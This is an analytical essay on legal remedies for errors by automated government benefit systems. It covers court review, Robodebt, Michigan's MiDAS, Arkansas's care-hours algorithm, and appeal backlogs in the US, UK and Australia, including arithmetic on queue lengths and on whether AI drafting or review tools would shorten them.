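A tribunal can grant Ms A's claim without discovering that the agency's code applies the wrong test to everyone else. A court is better placed to correct the code, because its ruling on what the statute means governs later cases as well as hers. But very few claimants get to court, and judges usually return the case to the agency and rarely order it to find other people affected by the same error.

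### What a court asks

The judge does not decide whether Ms A is disabled. The grounds for challenging a refusal differ between countries, but most concern the agency's power, its procedure, its reasons or whether the result was rational.

| Ground | What the court asks | Example from Ms A's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Did the law allow the agency to decide the claim in this way? | The code requires twelve months of past disability, but the statute asks whether the disability is likely to last twelve months |
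| Procedure | Did the agency take the steps the law requires and give her a fair chance to respond? | The agency lost her specialist's letter and never told her that it had no medical evidence |
| Reasons | Did the agency explain the result well enough for her and the court to check it? | The refusal states only that she does not meet the medical criteria |
| Rationality | Could a reasonable decision-maker have reached this result on this evidence? | The only medical letter states that she cannot walk 50 metres, and the agency found that she can |

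Judges normally decide questions of law for themselves. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the US Supreme Court ended a 40-year practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges defer much more on questions of fact. Bourns and Sheffner explain in *Social Security Litigation in Federal Courts* (2017) that an American court upholds a factual finding in a disability case if a reasonable mind would accept the evidence for it as adequate. If one doctor wrote that Ms A can walk 50 metres and another that she cannot, the agency may generally believe either.

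Judicial deference to an agency's findings makes most sense when an experienced official has weighed the evidence. It is harder to justify when software made the finding and no official looked at the evidence. A judge who sees only the signed decision may not know this happened, so the agency should have to disclose it in the file it sends to court.

Courts usually send a case back to the agency because the legislature gave the agency the job of deciding claims and the court cannot assess Ms A's health. American judges can order payment if the evidence leaves no real doubt. Otherwise the agency can refuse her again, and how it may use its software depends on why it lost. If the court objected only to the agency's reasons, the agency can run the same program and give a better explanation. If the court rejected the twelve-month test, refusing her again on that basis would be unlawful, but she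 might have to sue again to prove it. Her lawyer should therefore ask the court to declare what the statute means and to order that an official decide the claim without the disputed code.

### Why American courts send back so many disability cases

Disability refusals produce far more appeals to the American federal courts than any other kind of agency decision, with just over 18,000 cases in 2015. The law professors Gelbach and Marcus studied these cases for a federal agency that advises on administrative procedure. According to Bourns and Sheffner's summary, the courts sent 45% of them back, either for a new decision or for payment. This figure apparently includes the cases, about 15% of all appeals, that the benefits agency asked to have returned before the court considered them.

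The 45% describes only people who lost at a hearing and kept appealing. An administrative law judge could expect a court to return about 3% of their decisions. Comparing remands with new cases in the same year is also misleading. SSA's *Court Remands and New Court Cases Filed* lists 6,993 remands and 18,779 new cases for the 2013 fiscal year, a ratio of 37%. But a case can take years, so many of those remands came from cases filed in earlier years, when claimants filed fewer.

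Gelbach and Marcus conclude that the courts would probably return many cases even if both they and the agency were doing their jobs adequately. Administrative law judges each have to issue about 500 to 700 decisions a year. They see letters in which the same doctors describe different patients in the same phrases, and may come to distrust such letters. Federal judges see fewer cases and spend longer on each. The agency also rarely appeals when it loses, and filed only one appeal in 2014, partly because an appeal needs approval from a long chain of officials that ends with the Solicitor General. Claimants therefore choose almost all the cases that go to the higher courts, which probably moves the case law in their favour.

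The rate varied from 21% in one district to 76% in another. Each district belongs to a circuit, a group of districts that must follow the rulings of the same appeals court. The average was 36.9% in the three strictest circuits and 58.2% in the four most generous, and the circuit accounted for about 45% of the variation between districts. A few unusual judges did not explain the rest. Gelbach and Marcus suggest that some of the agency's hearing offices write weaker decisions than others, so some courts receive worse cases. Interviews in three districts supported this, but there was too little data to test it. Their explanation is plausible, given how much administrative law judges differ even within one office.

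In *Inconsistency and Angst in District Court Resolution of Social Security Disability Appeals*, Krent and Morris (2016) also found large differences between circuits, which they attribute to each circuit's "culture". But they found low remand rates in the First Circuit, while Gelbach and Marcus found high rates in most of its districts. A single circuit's rate may therefore depend heavily on which cases and years a study covers.

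These differences are awkward for an agency that uses the same software nationwide. The Social Security Administration generally applies one standard everywhere, and follows a conflicting appeals court ruling only within that court's circuit, after issuing a formal notice called an acquiescence ruling. GAO's *Disability Programs* (2007) noted long-standing concerns about how the agency responds to conflicting court rulings. If the software cannot apply a different rule in each circuit, the agency will keep making decisions it knows the local court will overturn.

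### Arkansas: an agency that tried to keep its formula

In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm instead of nurses to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says federal officials had approved its new care programme on the understanding that it would use an objective tool. Seven recipients sued in January 2017. According to Justia's summary of the state Supreme Court's judgment, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, they complained that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43%. The court upheld a temporary order in their favour.

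In May 2018 a trial judge, Wendell Griffen, ruled that the department had not given the public adequate notice of the change, and barred it from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted a rule. The department responded with an emergency rule. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018), Griffen ordered the department to stop for the second time in just over a week, and told its lawyers to explain why he should not hold it in contempt of court. The programme served about 8,800 people.

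The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that a federal official had told the department the state could not go back to nurses' discretion and that no other method had approval. The state Supreme Court later overturned the contempt order. Chief Justice Dan Kemp dissented, writing that the department appeared to have "circumvented" the May ruling by "running to the legislature", according to the newspaper.

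The claimants had won on procedure, so the department could try to fix the fault by adopting the same formula through the correct procedure. Griffen's ruling did not settle whether the formula gave people enough care. Before an agency launches a system, it should arrange a lawful fallback, such as temporary decisions by nurses. Without one, it has a strong reason to keep using the system after a court has stopped it.

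A federal judge in Idaho went further in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016). Idaho used a formula to set budgets for people with developmental disabilities and at first refused to disclose it, calling it a trade secret. Once the claimants' lawyers obtained the formula, they showed that the state had built it on poor data. The judge held that the formula was so unreliable that its use violated due process, a fault that an agency cannot cure with a public notice.

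### A decision to challenge and code to inspect

Judicial review usually requires that someone has made a decision. In the tax case *Pintarich* (2018), the majority held that a computer-generated letter did not record one. Justice Kerr dissented, partly because complex decisions made without human thought were becoming common. His approach is better suited to automated systems, because the majority's view lets an agency send a favourable letter and later disown it.

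In *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), Spain's Supreme Court required the government to provide the source code of a program called BOSCO. The program determines whether someone is a "vulnerable" or "severely vulnerable" consumer and so qualifies for a discount on electricity, according to the legal commentary *Comentario de la Sentencia del Tribunal Supremo 1119/2025*. Civio, a Spanish transparency foundation, had asked the government for BOSCO's technical documentation in 2018, and the ruling came after years of litigation. OBSERVACOM, a Latin American organisation that studies media regulation, reports that the court rejected the argument that intellectual property rights prevented disclosure.

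The judgment treats access to public information as an enforceable constitutional right but weighs it against other interests, so it does not oblige every agency to publish all its code. Code alone would also mean little to most claimants, which is why the EU court in the Dun & Bradstreet case required an intelligible explanation instead. Source code is most useful to organisations like Civio, whose programmers can compare each condition in it with the statute and could see a mistake such as Ms A's twelve-month test before anyone had appealed. If the system is a language model, outside experts would learn much less from the code, because no single line contains the rule that led to a refusal. They would need to run the model on test cases.

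### Damages for false accusations in Michigan

A court that sets a decision aside does not normally compensate the person for harm the decision has already caused. This gap was serious in Michigan, where from 2013 to 2015 a system called MiDAS searched unemployment claims for fraud. When an employer's records conflicted with a claimant's, the software sent the claimant an online questionnaire. If the claimant did not reply within ten days, the software could find fraud automatically. Many people had stopped checking their online accounts because they no longer received benefits. The state demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took some of the money from wages and tax refunds.

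The state later reviewed these findings. Of the 40,195 that software had made alone, 85% were wrong. The 93% that Ho and colleagues cite matches the error rate in an earlier review of 22,427 cases. Officials had taken some part in another 22,589 findings, and 44% of those were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the difference in error rates does not show how much the officials helped. But a system in which 44% of findings are wrongful accusations needs more human involvement than these officials provided.

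Grant Bauserman and others sued in 2015. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held 4–3 that they could claim damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process, although no statute provided for such claims. The state agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in 2024. Damages give an agency a financial reason to test its software before launch, but they can take nine years to arrive, so they are a poor way to help someone who cannot pay the rent.

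### How Robodebt worked

Australia's Robodebt scheme involved many more people, and its fault was simple. From 2015 to 2019, the welfare agency compared the earnings people reported while on benefits with the annual income on their tax records. Entitlement depended on income in each two-week period, but if the agency had only the annual figure, the software divided it by 26 and assumed that the person had earned the same amount in every period.

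Suppose a benefit pays A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Mr C is unemployed for 13 fortnights and correctly receives A$550 in each. He then finds a job and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the rest of the year, without claiming anything. His annual income is A$26,000, so the software assumes A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when he earned nothing. At that income he would have been entitled to only A$100:

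benefit at the averaged income = 550 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$100

alleged debt = 13 × (550 − 100) = A$5,850

Mr C owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady income all year, but many people claim benefits because their income varies.

The agency asked people to correct the figures, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they could not, or never saw the letter, the agency generally relied on the average. The agency should have had to show that Mr C owed money, but it reversed the usual burden of proof and made him show that he did not.

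### What the tribunal did and how the agency responded

Some people appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, as the national tribunal was then called. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, ruled that an average could not prove a debt. He reached the same conclusion in several other cases. Other members also set aside debts based on averages, and they sometimes told the agency to recalculate from actual earnings.

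The agency could have appealed to a higher level of the tribunal, which published its decisions, and from there to the Federal Court, but it did not. It generally carried out the ruling in the individual case and kept using averaging for everyone else. In 2023 a royal commission found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the proposal did not appear to comply with the law. In 2018 a private law firm drafted advice that averaging was unlawful, and the department that had requested the advice left it as a draft.

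In early 2019 a nurse, Madeleine Masterton, challenged a debt in the Federal Court with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. The agency recalculated the debt as zero, so the court had no dispute left to decide. Legal Aid then brought a case for Deanna Amato. The agency had demanded about A$2,750 from her and taken her tax refund. When it obtained figures for her actual earnings, it reduced the debt to A$1.48, but this time the case continued.

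On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based on averaging alone. Eight days later, in *Amato v Commonwealth*, it agreed to court orders declaring the demand invalid because the agency had no adequate evidence for the debt. The orders concerned only Amato, but the government had no better defence for the other debts raised this way.

In May 2020 the Australian government promised to refund A$721 million to 373,000 people, covering 470,000 debts. It used its own records to identify these people, so most did not have to prove their case. A class action settled that November for another A$112 million. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million after evidence from the royal commission led the claimants' lawyers to reopen the case.

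### Why hundreds of correct rulings did not stop it

Tribunal members had understood the mistake and set averaged debts aside hundreds of times before *Amato*, but the scheme survived because each ruling decided only one person's debt. A member could cancel Mr C's debt but could not order the agency to stop averaging, and other members did not have to follow the ruling.

The decisions were also unpublished, so someone who received a similar letter the next week had no way to find out that the tribunal had already rejected the calculation. The agency knew, because it was a party to every case. It could accept each loss without risking a public judgment. Claimants who had won had no reason to appeal, so only the agency could have taken Carney's ruling to a higher court.

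The agency also had little to lose by continuing. Even a thousand successful appeals would have affected only about 0.2% of the 470,000 debts, so the agency kept demanding money from almost everyone. A much faster tribunal would have helped the people who appealed but would not have changed this. The rulings also needed to affect people who had not appealed.

Some of these faults now have a remedy. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old tribunal in October 2024, must publish decisions that involve a significant point of law or have significant implications for government policy. Its president can also tell ministers and agencies about systemic problems. These changes make it harder for an agency to lose cases unnoticed, but they do not require it to suspend a system or reopen other people's cases.

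### The 964 people whose payments stopped

After the Robodebt scandal, another Australian system, described earlier, cancelled payments unlawfully because its code still made cancellation compulsory after Parliament had made it discretionary. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that nobody noticed the mistake from April 2022 until September 2023, when outside lawyers raised it while advising on something else.

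Two agencies ran quality checks throughout that time. The employment department tested whether new software releases followed its business rules, but could not show that it had tested those rules against the law. Services Australia, which pays benefits, checked whether legislation supported individual decisions, but assumed that it supported automatic cancellation. Checks of this kind can find only an official's departure from the usual procedure, not a fault in the procedure itself.

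After the warning, the department took almost six weeks to ask formally for legal advice. It received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations in July. The Ombudsman concluded that the department should have acted once it had the draft. If the 985 cancellations were spread evenly over the period of about 27 months, around 350 of them took place after the outside lawyers had raised the problem.

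The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that First Nations people made up 46% of those who lost their payments, compared with about 16% of people using the same employment service. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or difficulty with reading. Each person lost at least four weeks' income and had to apply again to restore the payment. Many of them would have found it very hard to appeal.

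The employment department (DEWR) did not contact the affected people about compensation until June 2025. Its web page *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures* explains how it reviewed the cases. Staff examined the records behind each cancellation. If the original decision had overlooked relevant information in those records, the department repaid the lost income. If the records contained too little information, or staff thought the cancellation had been appropriate, the person had to supply more information, for example about an illness or a lack of transport.

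By December 2025 the department had arranged repayment of A$872,963.80 to 604 people, an average of about A$1,445. It argued that the compensation scheme required proof of actual loss, and that some people would have lost their payments even if an official had considered their circumstances. Some probably would have, but nobody can reliably reconstruct how an official would have exercised the discretion three years earlier, and the records are incomplete partly because no official exercised it at the time. The Ombudsman called the approach unfair because it made people gather old evidence to correct the agencies' mistake. Repaying the other 360 people at the same average would have cost about A$520,000 and saved much of the work of reviewing 985 decisions individually.

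Compensation may also be due to a much larger group, the people whose payments stopped because they did not reconnect with their employment service within four weeks. *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026) quotes an estimate by Economic Justice Australia, a group of legal centres, that around 310,000 people lost payments illegally. The figure comes from campaigners against these penalties, and the government has not confirmed it.

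The department resumed cancellations under this rule on 26 October 2026. Its secretary, Duggan, had promised in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* to restart each power only when satisfied that the software and the decision process complied with the law. The power behind the 964 cancellations is due to return in early 2027, with more human involvement. In 2022, Parliament required a set of digital safeguards for job seekers, but DEWR was still considering comments on a draft when the cancellations resumed.

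### What a duty to reopen like cases would require

A legislature could require an agency that loses a case on a general point to correct every other case that point affects. Each part of this duty would address a weakness in the Australian cases.

**Published rulings.** The tribunal should publish every decision that rejects a rule, formula or type of evidence used in an automated system, with the claimant's name removed. It should record the ground for each rejection in a standard form, so that advisers and the agency can find similar rulings. The record should include cases the agency concedes, because otherwise the agency can avoid an adverse ruling by paying the strongest claimants, as it did with Masterton. The Social Security Administration has recorded the reasons for court remands since 2008 and uses them to look for recurring problems, so a large agency can keep such a record.

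When a tribunal holds that an automated rule conflicts with the law, the agency should have to appeal or stop using the rule within 28 days. This duty would have required the agency that used averaging to choose in April 2017, about two and a half years before it abandoned the practice. Written legal advice that a system is probably unlawful should have the same effect, even if it is only a draft, because the agencies in both Australian cases had such a draft and kept using their systems.

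The agency's right to appeal largely answers the objection that one mistaken tribunal member could halt a national system. While the appeal is pending, the agency could keep using the disputed rule for new claims if the higher court agreed, but it should not stop existing payments or collect debts under that rule. Suspending the rule also need not stop the software from granting claims. If the court rejected Ms A's twelve-month test, the agency could continue to pay everyone who passed it, and officials would decide the claims of those who failed.

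When an error is one of fact, a legal ruling is a poor trigger for reviewing other cases, because a letter missing from one file is little evidence of errors in other files. The agency could instead set a threshold, such as five decisions reversed in three months because the same scanning system lost documents. Once it reached the threshold, it would have to audit a random sample of that system's cases.

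The agency can search for affected files only by using the data it has stored, so for every decision it needs to keep the software version, the rule that led to the result, and the facts the software used. Suppose 3,000 people failed the same twelve-month test as Ms A. If the agency applies the correct test to their stored records, it might find that 1,200 clearly qualify, that 1,000 fail another valid condition, and that the records of 800 do not show how long their disability was likely to last. Officials would need to contact only those 800.

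Errors by a language model are harder to trace, because no stored field records that the model misread a sentence. The agency can run a corrected model on the old files and have officials check the cases where the result changes. This will miss errors the two models share, so the agency should also audit a random sample of the unchanged refusals. Searching refused claims will not find people who never applied because somebody told them about the wrong rule. The agency has to reach them through public notices and advice organisations.

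When the records show that the agency unlawfully withheld or took money, it should pay without waiting for a claim. The time limit for appealing should not apply, since the people affected had no way of knowing about the fault. The agency should also remove the old decision from its records, so that it does not block later applications as Mr D's visa cancellation did. People who borrowed money or lost their home because of the mistake could claim separately for those losses.

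The current Australian process does not go this far. In October 2026, DEWR began inviting people in batches to claim compensation, using its own data to find those most likely to be eligible. Anyone else who thinks they qualify can also apply. This is better than waiting for people to discover the mistake, but those who have moved, distrust the agency or cannot manage the form will miss out on compensation.

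Cost is a serious argument against automatic repayment on this scale. If 310,000 people had each lost A$1,445, the total would be about A$450 million, although their average loss may be quite different from the earlier group's. Some of them would have lost their payments even under a lawful process. The agency could limit unjustified repayments by excluding cases where its records already prove that a lawful decision would have been the same. It should repay everyone else despite the uncertainty, because it made the unlawful decisions and was responsible for keeping the records.

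## Backlogs: what the queues for benefit and disability appeals show

When an agency reopens similar cases without being asked, the people affected do not have to appeal. Everyone else has to wait for an appeal to be decided, usually without the benefit they are claiming, and several of the queues are growing.

| Queue | Cases waiting | Recent change | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
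| US Social Security hearings | 362,272 (July 2026) | Up 30% since the start of October 2025 | 275 days |
| UK benefit tribunal | 129,000 (June 2026) | Up 63% in a year | 37 weeks |
| US Board of Veterans' Appeals | 169,747 (July 2025) | Lowest since September 2020 | 713 days for appeals with new written evidence, fiscal year 2025 |

The first row comes from SSA's *Caseload Analysis Report* (2026) and the second from *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly*. The veterans' figures come from Audacy's *Board of Veterans Appeals surpasses 92,000 completed appeals ahead of 92nd birthday* (2025) and from CCK Law, a firm that represents veterans. In Australia, the 76% rise in new disability cases that Lyons reported will lengthen the Administrative Review Tribunal's queue too, unless the tribunal closes cases that much faster.

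In early 2017 more than a million Americans were waiting for a Social Security hearing, and the average case took about 600 days. The queue then shrank for years as fewer people applied and the agency hired more judges. Advocator, a firm that represents claimants, reports in *Social Security Hearing Updates 2026* (2026) that the queue reached a 30-year low in 2024. It attributes the rise since then largely to more cases arriving from reconsideration. According to Allsup (2026), another such firm, the agency had forecast a smaller increase, to 349,000 waiting cases by the end of the fiscal year in September. The queue had passed that level by March.

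The British queue has followed a similar path. It fell from 125,000 in early 2018 to 32,000 in the summer of 2021, partly because the pandemic reduced the number of appeals, and has since climbed back to its old peak, though the latest figure may be about 5,000 too high because of a data problem. Between April and June 2026 the tribunal received 46,000 appeals, 55% more than a year earlier, but closed only 31,000, 9% more. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs* (2026) attributes much of the long-term growth in tribunal appeals to more people applying for benefits and other entitlements.

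The queue for veterans' appeals is the exception. Magesh and colleagues cite average waits of five to seven years in 2017, but by July 2025 the Board of Veterans' Appeals was issuing about 2,550 decisions a week, more than ever before.

### Why a published waiting time can be too short

When a queue is neither growing nor shrinking, a simple formula connects its length with the wait:

cases waiting = new cases per month × average wait in months

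The Social Security queue stayed almost the same length in July 2026. About 41,800 new cases arrived, and the cases that closed had taken an average of 275 days, or about nine months. The formula predicts about 378,000 waiting cases, close to the actual 362,272.

In a growing queue, the published average is a poor guide for someone who appeals today. It describes people who already have their decision, and who joined when the queue was shorter. A better estimate is:

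expected wait = cases waiting ÷ decisions per month

The British tribunal closes about 10,300 benefit cases a month, so its backlog of 129,000 would take twelve and a half months to clear. If the tribunal took cases in order and kept to the same pace, someone who appealed at the end of June could expect to wait about 54 weeks, rather than the published 37. Each further quarter like the last one would add 15,000 cases to the backlog and six weeks to the wait.

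This delay in the statistics helps explain how an agency can report shorter waits while its queue grows. 401(k) Specialist's *Social Security’s Bisignano Reports ‘Record Low’ Wait Times, Yet Lawmakers Say Different* reports that Frank Bisignano, the head of the Social Security Administration, told Congress that hearing waits had fallen by nearly 80 days since 2024. That fall is compatible with a queue that grew by 30% in ten months. The share of waiting cases more than 120 days old was an earlier warning, rising from 51% in October to 62% in July, while the average time for completed cases began to rise only in May.

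Averages for completed cases can also hide very long waits among cases still pending. For 2023 the Board of Veterans' Appeals reported average times of 314 to 927 days, depending on the type of appeal. CCK Law's *CCK Shows Actual Wait Times for BVA Decisions Are Far Longer* estimates that the average appeal then before the Board had already been waiting 1,308 days. The firm has an interest in drawing attention to long waits, but both figures could be right, because if an office decides many of its newer cases first, the average for completed cases stays low while the older ones keep ageing. Agencies should therefore also publish the age of pending cases.

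### Veterans' appeals that go round again

Sending a case back creates more work. Suppose that each decision has a chance r of being sent back and decided again. If r is 40%, then 100 appeals need 100 decisions, followed by another 40, then 16, then about 6, and so on. The total is 167. In general,

decisions per case = 1 + r + r² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

If 40% of decisions are followed by the case returning for another decision, judges make an average of 1.67 decisions per case, two thirds more than if no cases returned. Reducing that share to 20% would lower the average to 1.25, which would increase capacity as much as hiring a third more judges.

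The Board of Veterans' Appeals sends back almost this many. It remanded 39% of appeals wholly or partly in fiscal year 2025, according to department data in *7 Years of the Appeals Modernization Act* (Hennings, 2026). Hennings is a former judge of the Board who now represents veterans. But the full formula exaggerates the Board's own burden. Remanded cases used to come back to the Board, but under a reform that took effect in 2019, they go to the department as "supplemental claims", the route for claims with new evidence, and the Board sees them again only if the veteran files a new appeal.

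If s is the share of remanded cases that return, the Board makes 1 ÷ (1 − r × s) decisions per case. With r at 39%:

| Remanded cases that return to the Board | Board decisions per case | Extra work for the Board |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.64 | 64% |
| Half | 1.24 | 24% |
| A quarter | 1.11 | 11% |

Nobody outside the department can tell which row is closest, because its statistics don't separate supplemental claims that follow a remand from all the others. Whatever the share, the department has to decide the remanded claims again, so the Board's queue can shrink while some of its work moves elsewhere. Supplemental claims rose from 50,102 in fiscal year 2019 to 685,669 in 2025, although Hennings attributes most of the growth to a 2022 law that extended benefits to veterans exposed to toxic substances.

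The statistics also count a veteran's single long wait as several short ones. Veterans can ask for a "higher-level review", in which a senior official re-examines the existing file. If the official finds that the department failed to gather evidence it should have, the claim becomes a supplemental claim. Each step has its own target of 125 days, so a veteran could wait 250 days even if the department met both targets. The department's inspector general, VA OIG, criticised the published waiting times as unclear about these veterans.

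The court above the Board also sends cases back to it. Veterans appeal 8% to 9% of the Board's decisions, and the court returns about 80% of those it reviews, so roughly 7% of all Board decisions come back. Hennings cites research that when the court objects to the Board's reasons, the Board often reaches the same result again with better reasons. These cases add to the queue without helping many of the veterans who brought them.

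The most useful way to reduce remands is to find their causes. Most remands in fiscal year 2023 concerned medical examinations and opinions, and many of the gaps should therefore have been visible before a judge opened the file. GAO concluded in its 2023 review that the Board could not address or fully understand the causes of its most common errors and remands.

### What waiting does to people

Some claimants die or go bankrupt while waiting for a decision on their appeal. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that about 7% of veterans with an appeal in 2017 died while waiting. GAO reported in 2020 that of about 9 million people who had appealed against Social Security disability refusals since 2008, nearly 110,000 (1.2%) had died before a final decision. It also found that between 2014 and 2019, about 48,000 people (1.3% of those who appealed) filed for bankruptcy while their appeals were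 pending.

Neither figure proves that the delay caused the harm. People who claim disability benefits are often seriously ill, and many are in debt by the time they apply because they have stopped working. But bankruptcy is an extreme outcome, and a person can fall behind on rent or borrow from relatives for a year without appearing in these statistics.

The evidence of cause and effect is better for employment. In *Does Delay Cause Decay?* (2015), David Autor, Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand studied applicants for American disability insurance. Applicants are assigned almost at random to the examiners who decide first claims, and some examiners work more slowly than others. Applicants with slow and fast examiners should therefore differ only in how long they waited. The team also separated the effect of waiting from the effect of receiving the benefit, which itself discourages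 work.

An extra 2.1 months of waiting caused a fall of 0.36 percentage points in the share of applicants who later earned enough to count as doing substantial work. Only about 10% of applicants worked at this level, so this was a relative fall of 3.5%. Average annual earnings fell by $178, or 5.1%. One likely reason is that applicants avoid working while they wait, because earnings could count against their claim, and returning to work becomes harder the longer they are away from it.

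The effect was concentrated among people who received the benefit at the first stage, so it may not apply to people who appeal. If it did, and if each month of waiting had the same effect, a nine-month wait for a hearing would lower the employment rate by about 1.5 percentage points, and about one in seven of the people who would otherwise have returned to substantial work would not.

### How agencies have tried to shorten the queues

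The Social Security Administration has been getting more decisions from fewer judges. Between October 2025 and July 2026, the number of judges on duty fell from 990 to 922, while decisions per available judge rose from 1.56 to 2.06 per working day. Overtime rose from about 350 hours per working day to about 3,300. October was an unusually slow month, probably because of the federal government shutdown, and the number of decisions per judge per day has hardly changed since February.

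In October, new cases exceeded decisions by 694 per working day, but by July decisions were slightly ahead and the queue had stopped growing. Fewer new cases accounted for 54% of that change and more decisions for 46%. If new cases return to last winter's level, the queue will start growing again, even at the current pace of decisions.

Judges granted about the same share of claims at the faster pace. According to Chronicle Legal, the share in the 12 months to July 2026 was less than one percentage point below that in fiscal year 2024. This is mildly reassuring, though a steady rate could also hide an increase in both wrongful grants and wrongful denials.

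Deciding strong cases on the documents avoids the wait for a hearing. Since February 2026 the agency's senior attorneys have again been issuing decisions. They can do this without a hearing if the file justifies granting the claim in full. This saves time fairly safely, because the attorneys cannot refuse a claim and weaker cases go on to a judge. But they issued only 300 decisions in July, 0.7% of the total.

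Veterans can choose between a hearing, an appeal with new written evidence, and a direct review of the existing file. In fiscal year 2025 the Board granted at least part of the claim in 40% of appeals in the hearing group, 41% in the written evidence group and 34% in the direct review group. Hennings argues that most veterans should skip the hearing, because it adds a long wait and written evidence can usually make the same points. The similar success rates for hearings and written evidence support this only weakly, since different kinds of cases go into each group. Hennings acknowledges that some veterans need to be heard in person, for example when the dispute is about their credibility.

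Early settlement removes cases from the queue that the claimant would probably win. In Britain, the share of benefit appeals that closed without a hearing rose from 31% to 35% in the year to spring 2026, while the overturn rate at hearings stayed at 60%. The 35% includes both appeals that claimants withdrew and appeals that the department conceded, so the rise could mean better settlements or more people giving up.

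The US Social Security Administration also uses AI to flag possible errors in disability decisions and to group similar claims so that staff can review them more efficiently, according to Magesh and colleagues. An older predictive model picks out new applications that are very likely to succeed and sends them to examiners for a quick decision. Flagging errors could shorten the queue by preventing remands, even if it saves no time on the first draft. The predictive model helps people whose claims are easy to grant, but probably not someone like Ms A, whose decisive letter is missing.

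### When faster first decisions fill the next queue

The American agencies have had more success with first claims than with appeals. At Social Security, the average time for a first disability decision fell by 40 days between fiscal years 2024 and 2026, according to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026), and the backlog of first claims fell by 23%. The queue for hearings began to grow in the same period.

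Part of that growth would happen even if every decision were correct. Suppose an agency clears 200,000 old claims, refuses 60% of them, and a third of the refused claimants eventually ask for a hearing. The tribunal then receives 40,000 extra cases, about as many as Social Security's judges now get in a month. The surge should pass once the old claims are gone, unless deciding faster has also made the decisions worse.

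The Department of Veterans Affairs may have that problem. It hired 9,000 more claims staff between fiscal years 2022 and 2024, brought back compulsory overtime in 2025 and automated some of the work of assembling evidence, according to Air Force Times' *VA claims backlog drops below 70,000 for first time in six years*. The average first decision now takes about 78 days. But NOTUS's *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* reports that pending higher-level reviews have doubled since President Trump took office in January 2025. A Board employee told NOTUS that more cases were arriving with very basic errors.

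More decisions lead to more reviews, so the doubling alone does not establish that quality fell. The employee's account is more direct evidence, but it comes from one person. The share of higher-level reviews that succeeded rose slightly, from 22.5% in fiscal year 2024 to 24.2% in 2025, and Hennings thinks reviewers have become more willing to disagree with the first decision. A random audit of old and recent claims could settle whether quality fell, provided the auditors did not know when each claim was first decided.

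### Are chatbots producing more appeals?

Chatbots probably lead to some additional appeals, because they can turn a few notes into a competent letter, but there is little evidence that they are already increasing the number of appeals noticeably. The War Horse describes a Marine Corps veteran who had never used a computer before going back to school and who recently used ChatGPT to file his disability claim. This is a single case, and it involved a first claim, not an appeal.

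The recent jump in British appeals coincided with the spread of chatbots but seems to have other causes as well. Appeals about Disability Living Allowance rose by 187% in a year and those about Universal Credit by 48%. Chatbots were equally available to both groups of claimants, so they cannot easily explain such a large difference.

An agency could look for an effect of chatbots on appeals by tracking the share of refusals that people appeal, separately for each benefit. If the share rises while the letters, the rules and the help from advisers stay the same, chatbots become a more plausible explanation. The agency should also check whether the additional appeals succeed. If they do, that would suggest chatbots are helping people who would otherwise have given up. The British overturn rate of 60% can't yet be used to check this, because most of the cases closed in spring 2026 began the previous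 year.

### Would a second model clear a backlog?

People who say that AI will clear a backlog may mean that it will help staff write decisions faster, which would raise the number of decisions made each month. Or they may mean that it will prevent wrong refusals from becoming appeals, which would reduce the number of new cases.

Faster writing has a limited effect if writing is only part of the job. If writing takes 30% of a tribunal's time on each case and a model halves that, the tribunal could decide 18% more cases (1 ÷ (1 − 0.15) = 1.18). The British tribunal would need to close 48% more just to stop its queue from growing. Even if the model eliminated the writing entirely, the gain would be only 43%. Nevada's drafting tool could have a larger effect because the state's referees spend hours on each ruling, but in the Colorado trial the software saved officials only four seconds per draft.

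A modest increase in decisions is more useful when a queue is already stable. If Social Security's judges decided 10% more cases than in July and new cases kept arriving at the same rate, the queue would return to its October 2025 size in about 20 months.

Preventing wrong refusals could help more, but how much depends on which mistakes the second model can find. Suppose that 60% of the 46,000 appeals a quarter would succeed at a hearing, and that a second model caught 40% of those wrong refusals before the refusal letters went out. New appeals would fall by 24%, to about 35,000 a quarter. The tribunal closes 31,000 cases a quarter, so the queue would still grow, but by about 4,000 a quarter instead of 15,000.

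Even this is probably too optimistic. Of the disability decisions that British tribunals overturned in 2023, only 56% were overturned mainly because the tribunal took a different view of substantially the same facts. If the second model can catch mistakes only in that group, and again finds 40% of them, new appeals fall by 13%, to about 40,000. Officials would also have to check the cases the model flags, and if the agency moved staff from preparing appeals to do this, it would lose part of the gain.

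The agency could also run the model on appeals already waiting and ask officials to settle the strongest. If officials settled 20% of the British queue, nearly 26,000 people would get their money without a hearing. That would be well worth doing for them, but at the present rate new appeals would return the queue to its current length within about five months.

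## Choosing and ordering the stages

Settling strong appeals early helps people already in a queue. An agency designing an appeal system also has to decide which reviewers see a case, and in what order.

| | Second model | Official on internal review | Tribunal | Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it can change | Whatever the agency allows, such as granting a claim or referring it | The decision, if the official can override the software | The decision, within the limits the law sets | Usually only whether the decision stands |
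| New evidence | Only if somebody adds it to the file | Usually | Usually | Rarely |
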